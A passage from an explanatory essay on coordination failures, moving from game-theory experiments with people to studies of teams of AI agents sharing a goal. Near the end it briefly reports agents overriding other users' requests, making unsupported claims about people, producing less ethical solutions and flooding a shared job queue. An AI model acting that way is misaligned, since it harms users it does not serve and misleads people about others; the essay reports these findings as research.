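| **Median game, no messages** | 2 of 8 | $8.76 |
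| **Median game, messages** | 7 of 8 | $9.75 |
| **Minimum game, no messages** | 0 of 4 | $4.44 |
| **Minimum game, messages** | 6 of 8 | $7.60 |

In the minimum game, one low choice hurts everyone, so it is not enough for most players to choose 7. In the first round, 86% of the players who announced 7 also chose it. If nine players each independently keep their word with that probability, all nine do so only about a quarter of the time. In the two groups that failed, many players kept announcing 7 while choosing a lower number. One of these groups earned $3.90 per person, less than any group without messages.

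Sharing the payoff should make such announcements more trustworthy. In the original minimum game, a player who intends to choose 4 has a reason to announce 7, because she loses nothing if the others choose 7 and benefits if her announcement persuades someone to choose 4 instead of 1. If the group pools its earnings, she pays part of the cost of any effort above 4, so she wants the others to choose exactly 4 and has no reason to announce 7.

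### Moving in turn

Players who can see each other's moves may not need messages. Suppose player 2 in Hi-Lo sees player 1's choice before making her own. She will match it, since a mismatch gives her nothing. Player 1 can predict this, so he chooses High, which gives him 2, over Low, which gives him 1. Players using the Stackelberg heuristic only imagine this order of moves, but here player 2 sees the choice.

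Reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction. Take the three-player game that gives each player 10, 0, 4 or 9 when zero, one, two or three players choose B, and suppose the first player chooses A. If the second also chooses A, the third does too, and all get 10. If the second chooses B, the third does best to choose B as well, and all get 4. The second player therefore chooses A. If the first player chooses B instead, the other two do best to choose B too, and all get 9. So the first player chooses A, and the group reaches the best outcome, which players moving simultaneously might miss.

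The argument works in any finite common-payoff game in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. The last player chooses the action that gives the highest common payoff after those moves. The player before anticipates this and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first player, who can start the best combination of actions.

Taking turns does require the players to trust one another's reasoning. If player 2 in Hi-Lo were committed to Low whatever she saw, player 1 should choose Low too. These strategies are still a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on player 2 making a choice that would lower her payoff by 2 if player 1 ever chose High.

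Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with a technical standard when a better one is available. They found that it can't if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. But if firms are unsure about one another's preferences, they may stay with the old standard even when they would all gain by switching.

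Suppose, for example, that a firm that prefers the new standard gains 1 if both firms switch and loses 2 if it switches alone. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the other firm dislikes the new standard and would never follow. Going first then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the firm waits. If both firms prefer the new standard but hold this belief, neither switches.

Farrell and Saloner (1986) argue in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that even without such doubts, if users have to switch gradually, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else. Members of a team with one shared payoff would split those losses, but their payoff would still be lower during the transition.

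### Taking turns again and again

A team that has already settled on a worse equilibrium can't go back to the start and choose in sequence. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) studied players who receive a shared payoff every round and take turns revising their choices. Each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

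They proved that once such players reach the best combination, they never leave it. Let *u*\* be the best payoff and *v* the lowest average payoff per round that an equilibrium could give players who are currently at the best combination. (An equilibrium here requires every player's plan to remain a best reply after any history of play.) The player whose turn it is can stay put, which gives *u*\* now and at least *v* from then on. Hence

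*v* ≥ (1 − δ)*u*\* + δ*v*,

which simplifies to *v* ≥ *u*\*.

They also proved that sufficiently patient players reach the best combination from any starting combination. At (Low, Low) in Hi-Lo, a player who switches to High reduces the payoff from 1 to 0 for one round. The other player then follows, because this secures 2 in every later round. Switching gives an average of 2δ per round and staying at Low forever gives 1, so switching is better if δ is above ½. It is then also better than waiting for the other player to switch first.

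The learners in the section on conventions also revised one at a time, but they stayed at Low because they compared only immediate payoffs. Foresight alone isn't enough to escape Low either. If two patient players always revise simultaneously, choosing Low forever remains an equilibrium, because neither can let the other see a switch before the other has to choose.

The theorem extends to any number of players and to random timing, as long as no two players revise at the same moment. The required patience depends on the payoffs. To move from all-B to all-A in the three-player game, the group has to accept a payoff of 4 in one round and 0 in the next, instead of 9 in each, before it gets 10. It loses 14 in those two rounds and gains 1 per round afterwards, so it needs 14 rounds at the best equilibrium to break even.

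The theorem also depends on the players having the same payoff. When they do, a player who punishes another for switching hurts himself just as much. When payoffs can differ, as in the stag hunt, a theorem by Prajit Dutta implies that there are again many equilibria, including bad ones, if very patient players take turns.

### Growing a group slowly

Pairs reach the best equilibrium of the minimum-effort game much more often than large groups do, so a large group might do better if it starts as a pair and adds people. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested this with groups of 12. Each player earned 90 cents a round if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1. Five groups started at full size, and the minimum fell to 1 in all of them.

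Other groups started with two players, who played five or six rounds before anyone else joined. Newcomers then joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round. Five of the nine kept a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five kept it at 7. In three more groups, the newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, and the minimum was 1 by the time there were eight players.

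The statistical evidence that slow growth helps is weak because there were so few groups, but none of the groups that started with 12 players ever had a minimum above 4. Players in some of the slowly grown groups also learned the wrong lesson. In one group, they came to expect the minimum to fall by 1 whenever someone joined, so they lowered their own choices.

In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one participant act as manager and decide how fast to add people. All four managers went too fast at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with 12 people at minimums of 6 and 7. A good leader may therefore do better than a fixed schedule, although the need to go slowly was apparently not obvious to the managers.

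### Temporary incentives

Weber's method doesn't help a group that is already large and stuck. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, which appeared in its final form in 2006, tried to rescue groups of four. Each player chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the group),

where *B* is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds *B* was 6, and the minimum effort was zero in 71% of cases. A player who raised her effort from 0 to 10 would lose 50 if anyone stayed at zero and gain only 10 if everyone joined her. If the other three choose independently, she needs to be 94% sure of each of them.

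Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14. All three increases improved coordination, and the largest worked no better than the smallest. If players responded only to the odds, the largest should have worked better, because the confidence a player needs in each partner falls to 86% at a rate of 8 and to 71% at a rate of 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase works mainly as a signal to everyone to try again at the same time. A pause followed by an announcement of the old rate had no such effect, so a fresh start alone was not enough.

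In some groups the bonus later fell, sometimes to its original level, with little effect on players' efforts. Once a group had reached a better equilibrium, its members had a reason to stay there without the extra money. The rescue was less effective after 20 bad rounds than after ten. Players in this experiment could see everyone's effort. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that rescues succeed much less often when players see only the minimum.

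Coordination also depends on who is in the group. In *Coordination with Endogenous Contracts* (Cooper, Ioannou and Qi, 2017), a contract with a higher bonus rate was about twice as effective when a market decided who received it as when the experimenters assigned it at random. The researchers attribute 73% of this advantage to selection, meaning that players who were optimistic about coordination tended to end up with that contract. But this left the pessimists in the other groups, which did worse, so on average the market brought almost no improvement.

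### Working out a plan in advance

A team can avoid much of this trouble if someone finds the best combination of actions beforehand and tells each member what to do. The best combination is an equilibrium, so no member has a reason to depart from the plan alone. But finding that combination can be very hard.

With a complete payoff table and no private information, players can find the best outcome by looking for the largest entry. When players have private information, a plan must specify an action for every signal that each player might receive. Two players who each have 50 possible signals and two actions have 2¹⁰⁰ joint plans, or about 10³⁰. In 2001, Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern proved that deciding whether any plan achieves a given average payoff is NP-complete, even if each player moves only once. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

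A map-coloring game shows why the best plan can be hard to find. A referee privately names a region on a map to each of two players, and each player replies with one of three colors. They win by giving the same color if their regions are the same, and different colors if their regions are neighbors. A plan that always wins exists only if the whole map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors match, and deciding whether it can is a well-known NP-complete problem. Checking whether a plan is an equilibrium is easy, because each region can be checked separately to see whether a different color would win more often, but finding the best plan requires considering the colors of all the regions together.

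Planning over time is harder still. If an agent sees one of two things after each step and has two possible actions, a ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 possible histories, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ plans for that agent. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for even two agents with different information is as hard as any problem in the class NEXP. Some problems in that class provably have no efficient algorithm, so this one provably has none either. A single controller who always sees the full situation can find the best plan efficiently, so agents could have a much easier problem if they can share all their observations instantly and without reducing their payoff.

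Agents with unlimited computing power can still fail to coordinate if several plans are equally good and each agent works them out separately. The repair crews have two best plans, one that sends crew 1 north and crew 2 south, and one that does the reverse. If each crew's computer picks one of these plans at random, the crews go to the same place half the time. They could agree to use whichever plan comes first alphabetically, but this works only if both computers list the crews in the same order. If each lists its own crew first, "north, south" comes first for both, and both crews go north.

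In the map game, rearranging the three colors turns one perfect plan into another, so there are at least six. If each player computes a perfect coloring and then rearranges the colors at random, the players give the same color for the same region only a third of the time. A shared rule for breaking ties solves this problem, as it did for the separately trained agents in the previous section. But such a rule can fail when agents estimate payoffs from their own data, because small errors may lead them to rank two nearly equal plans differently. In that case, computing one plan and sending it to everyone is safer.

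## Teams of AI agents that share a goal

Developers increasingly give a joint task, such as writing a large program, to a team of AI agents. Even if each agent is aligned with the same goal, in the sense that it tries to achieve what the team's owner wants, the team might not do well. In Hi-Lo, for example, two players with identical goals can still be stuck at (Low, Low). But language models can talk, follow a leader and work from a common plan, so it takes experiments to find out how often real teams get stuck like this.

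### Is it enough to align each agent?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define miscoordination as any shortfall from the best result among agents with the same clear objective, so the term also covers dominated equilibria. They think a common objective is most likely where one person or company deploys several agents on a task. Such agents have no reason to lie to one another, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. Language models can exchange information very quickly, and models built from the same base model may predict each other more easily. (Copies of one model often coordinate in pairs without talking, although Sinishaw and colleagues found them far less reliable in teams.) Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become more capable. They worry more about agents with different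 goals, because greater capability could make conflict between them worse.

Yet they also argue, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results. Agents may have no time to communicate before they act, may not notice that they need to coordinate, or may use the same words for different things.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The first had learned to move right for an emergency vehicle and the second to move left. Each followed the rule it had learned, and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

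Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes from a series of experiments that neither smarter nor better-aligned agents will automatically coordinate. Cemri and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 after studying records of multi-agent systems at work. They argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better base models won't be enough, because a badly structured organization can fail however good its members are.

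Anthropic researchers found that agents working towards a common goal in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. This is another reason not to judge a team by testing its members separately, although it isn't a coordination failure, since the teams did better at their task.

### A test for dominated equilibria

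A poor result doesn't by itself show that a team is at a dominated equilibrium. Two conditions have to hold:

1. No single agent could improve the team's result by changing its own behavior while the others carry on as before.
2. Some change by several agents at once would improve the result.

Suppose ten agents with a shared goal exchange data in an outdated format. If one agent switches to a better format alone, the others can't read its files, but if all ten switched, the work would go faster. Staying with the outdated format is therefore a Pareto-dominated equilibrium.

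The first condition is harder to meet if the agents can talk, because "carrying on as before" includes reacting to messages in the usual way. If one agent could get everyone to switch by posting a suggestion, the team isn't in equilibrium, so a team that can talk is stuck only if the other agents would ignore or reject any such suggestion.

The agents must also be able to make the changes with the information and abilities they have. Otherwise, lost information or weak ability is a better explanation than coordination failure. If the agents want different things, there is no shared payoff to improve.

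The American and Indian driving models don't meet the first condition, because either could clear the road by adopting the other's rule. Because they were trained separately, they failed to reach any equilibrium, rather than settling on a worse one.

A full check would rerun a task with one agent changed, and then with several changed together. Most of the studies below changed the whole team's circumstances, so they provide better evidence about the effects of changing several agents together than about the effects of changing one.

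### Work that divides easily and work that doesn't

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. All had the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. They could talk on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. A team of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (small pieces of text). Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

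The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the code that both searched. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and each method found many that the other missed.

A dominated equilibrium is unlikely in this task because the agents' choices hardly interact, as in the simplest cases in team theory. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work, and one that finds an extra flaw improves the team's result even if no other agent changes what it does.

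Anthropic then gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a project with many interdependent parts. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents proposed changes to a shared program, and a change took effect only when someone merged it.

Five Claude models coordinated in very different ways. In teams of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

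The abandoned proposals look like miscoordination, since an agent could probably have improved the game by resolving the conflicts in its own proposal, even if the others changed nothing. Keeping to one's own files is a better candidate for a dominated equilibrium. If all the others treat their files as private, an agent that edits them will probably cause conflicts, but a team whose agents all shared their files might build a better game.

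However, the results don't confirm that sharing would have helped. All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so weak ability explains the final result better than a bad equilibrium does.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice when they should make different ones. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked the agents in another team each to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In both cases, an agent could have avoided the duplication by choosing something else, so these teams were not in equilibrium.

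Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured what happens when agents divide the work themselves. They gave three coding projects, each with 20 subtasks, to teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In one experiment they assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents talked and chose their own.

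| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Subtasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed relative to one agent** | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| **Failed tests** | 4 | 19 |
| **Extra time taken by the slowest agent** | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that organized themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work, and began subtasks before completing the ones they depended on. They also spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

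These errors are miscoordination too, because one agent could have avoided each error by waiting or picking another subtask. The most divisible projects had 18 independent subtasks. If five agents each pick one of 18 at random, their picks all differ only 54% of the time, and copies that prefer the same subtasks will pick the same one more often.

A disappointing speed isn't always a sign of poor coordination. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, if a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can be at most

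1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast as one. For five agents, this limit is 3.6 if 90% of the work can run in parallel and 1.2 if only 20% can. A team that reaches 1.2 in the second case is doing as well as possible, although it may be wasteful. On projects of that kind, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Information that doesn't reach the group

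Another Anthropic experiment tested whether agents would pool what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. In groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. If all four agents had tossed coins, at least three would have picked the right option 31% of the time.

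Weak reasoning about the facts can't explain this gap, since agents with all the facts did so well. Whether the groups were at a dominated equilibrium depends on what would have happened if one agent had insisted on the fact that only it knew. If the others would have changed their votes, that agent could have improved the result alone, and the problem was lost information. If they would have dismissed the fact because they seemed to agree already, no agent could have improved the result alone, as with the jurors who all vote "guilty". To do better, agents would have had to become both more willing to speak up and more willing to listen. The success rates don't show which was the case.

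Anthropic also tested whether agents could tell which of four scouts was feeding them false reports, and newer models generally did better. Making agents trust a lone dissenter more would help in the first experiment but make them easier to deceive in the second.

Teams also lost information in longer tasks. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners had to dig up ore and coal, a smelter to turn them into iron bars, and smiths to forge weapons from the bars. Each agent saw only its own surroundings, took one action per round and could coordinate only by chat, with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds.

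The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These models are smaller or older than the strongest current ones, so 52% is not an upper limit for AI teams today.

Shu and colleagues also classified the communication errors in Gemini's chats. The most common kind, at 38%, was a stale or redundant message. For example, an agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini, and in the tasks it failed, 26% of its actions were chat. An agent that replaced pointless messages with useful actions would help the team even if the others changed nothing, so these errors don't meet the first condition.

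Success also depended on knowledge of the game. Removing the written guide to recipes and resources reduced Gemini's success rate from 54% to 29% on a subset of 35 tasks.

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tried to separate skill at coordination from skill at the game itself. They tested 13 models in a survival game, with each team made up of copies of one model. Some tasks required several agents to act at the same moment, or one to finish what another had started within a short time. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 17.5% for coordinated ones. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordinated ones, so a model can be fairly good at the game and still coordinate poorly.

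Part of the difficulty was knowing when to coordinate, since agents that don't know a rock takes two to mine have no reason to meet at it. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when it knew only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also received the coordination rules and cues about which targets needed several agents.

Cemri and colleagues' classification of failures covers many more kinds of system. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), using a count of more than 200 records, reports that 42% of failures were faults in the specification or design of the system, 37% were breakdowns between agents, and 21% were inadequate checking of results.

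Only the breakdowns between agents clearly involve coordination. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) lists examples such as restarting a conversation, drifting off the task and ignoring what another agent said. One agent could often correct such an error alone. But a count of failures doesn't show what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently, so it can't establish that the agents were at an equilibrium or that a better outcome was available.

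### Weakest-link games and stag hunts

Dominated equilibria are easier to identify in simple games where researchers know all the payoffs. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models play a minimum-effort game, also known as a weakest-link game. Ten players, in two groups of five, each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned

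2 × (lowest effort among all ten) − (own effort).

The models played five rounds of a game in which each player earns 10 if everyone chooses 10 and nothing if everyone chooses 0. In the 1990 experiments, large groups of students playing a game with the same structure fell to the lowest effort within a few rounds. The models did much better, with 64% of results near the best outcome.

The models managed this even though effort had a private cost, which is encouraging for teams with a shared payoff. But the players in each game were copies of one model, which are more likely than people to choose the same number, and their training data may have included descriptions of the game. Teams that combine different developers' models could do worse. A result below the best outcome also doesn't necessarily mean that the players settled on a worse equilibrium, since they may not have matched at all.

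Kumar and colleagues also found that models choosing higher efforts wrote more accurate scientific reports when they worked in teams under a shared budget. This association remained after the researchers controlled for general ability and other factors.

There is less evidence on stag hunts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Models evidently differ much more in how they handle conflicting interests than in how well they coordinate. But an overall coordination rate doesn't measure how often players in a stag hunt reach the better equilibrium.

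Some tasks in the survival game resemble stag hunts, because an agent can take a small reward alone or try for a larger joint one. Others give no reward unless several agents act together. In those tasks, nobody trying is an equilibrium, since an agent that tries alone wastes its time. Teams stuck at this equilibrium would get low coordination scores, but so would teams that had not noticed the opportunity to act together. Gemma 4 improved after it received more information, which suggests that not noticing the opportunity explains at least part of the failure.

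Groups of models can also fail to settle on anything. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that when models could monitor their group only imperfectly, they overreacted and kept switching, unlike groups of people. The populations of agents in the naming game had the opposite problem, getting stuck at a convention.

### When each agent has its own user

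In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a different simulated user and had the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Depending on the model and setting, some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

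Each of these agents had its own user, so an agent that gives up part of the budget may help the group but disappoint that user. This is not a common-payoff game, and the results don't show that agents with one goal would fail in the same way. The single agent is responsible for all the users and also has all their requests in one place. The comparison alone can't show how much each of these advantages matters.

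An experiment by Anthropic with a shared job queue can also be mistaken for a coordination failure among agents with identical interests. Agents sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their jobs through, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. One agent could hardly relieve the congestion by slowing down alone, but all would have gained if all had slowed down. If each agent cares mainly about its own jobs, however, this is overuse of a common resource, a familiar result of conflicting interests.

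Agents with separate owners can also fail in ways that a single owner's team does not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its own list of failures with the one by Cemri and colleagues, who studied agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some failures on the older list, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. The 2026 list also includes new failures, such as an agent never discovering that another has a useful ability.

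### Which remedies helped?

Shu and colleagues tested several changes to teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents.

| Team in the role-playing game | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| **Chat, plus one agent that sees all messages and coordinates** | 60% |
| **Ordinary team with chat** | 52% |
| **One agent with all the roles and items** | 29% |
| **No chat** | 23% |
| **No chat, but a shared plan written by people** | 18% |
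| **Random actions** | 6% |

Chat made the biggest difference. Tessera and colleagues also found that communication contributed most to coordination in their survival game, and that memory and reasoning helped when agents used them to track multi-step plans.

The coordinator may have helped, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for the altered teams appear to come from about 35 tasks, and the ordinary team completed 54% of the subset of that size. If so, the team with a coordinator completed only two more tasks than the ordinary team. Even with a coordinator, teams failed 40% of the time, which Shu and colleagues attribute largely to difficulty planning far ahead and allocating resources.

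The shared plan didn't help agents that couldn't talk, and the slightly lower score may be due to chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that without chat, agents can't check one another's progress or repair a plan. By contrast, assigning subtasks in advance worked well for Mieczkowski and colleagues. They knew from the start which subtasks in their coding projects depended on which others, so the plan needed less repair.

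Appointing a leader had mixed results in other studies. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, it made little difference whether the prompt told agents to form teams, specified which teams to form, or made one agent the chief executive. In *Worse Together*, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved performance when agents shared a budget. Priorities may matter more there because the agents serve different users and need some way to decide whose request comes first.

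When Kumar and colleagues told models to think about what the other players believed, play moved slightly closer to the best outcome across their six games. Telling models to reason step by step had no effect. Tessera and colleagues found that teams of different models earned more from ordinary tasks than teams made up of copies of one model, but less from coordinated tasks.

For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running the task again did, so the improvement wasn't only due to having a second attempt. The agents still served different users, but some of their failures evidently came from acting before reading what the others had written.
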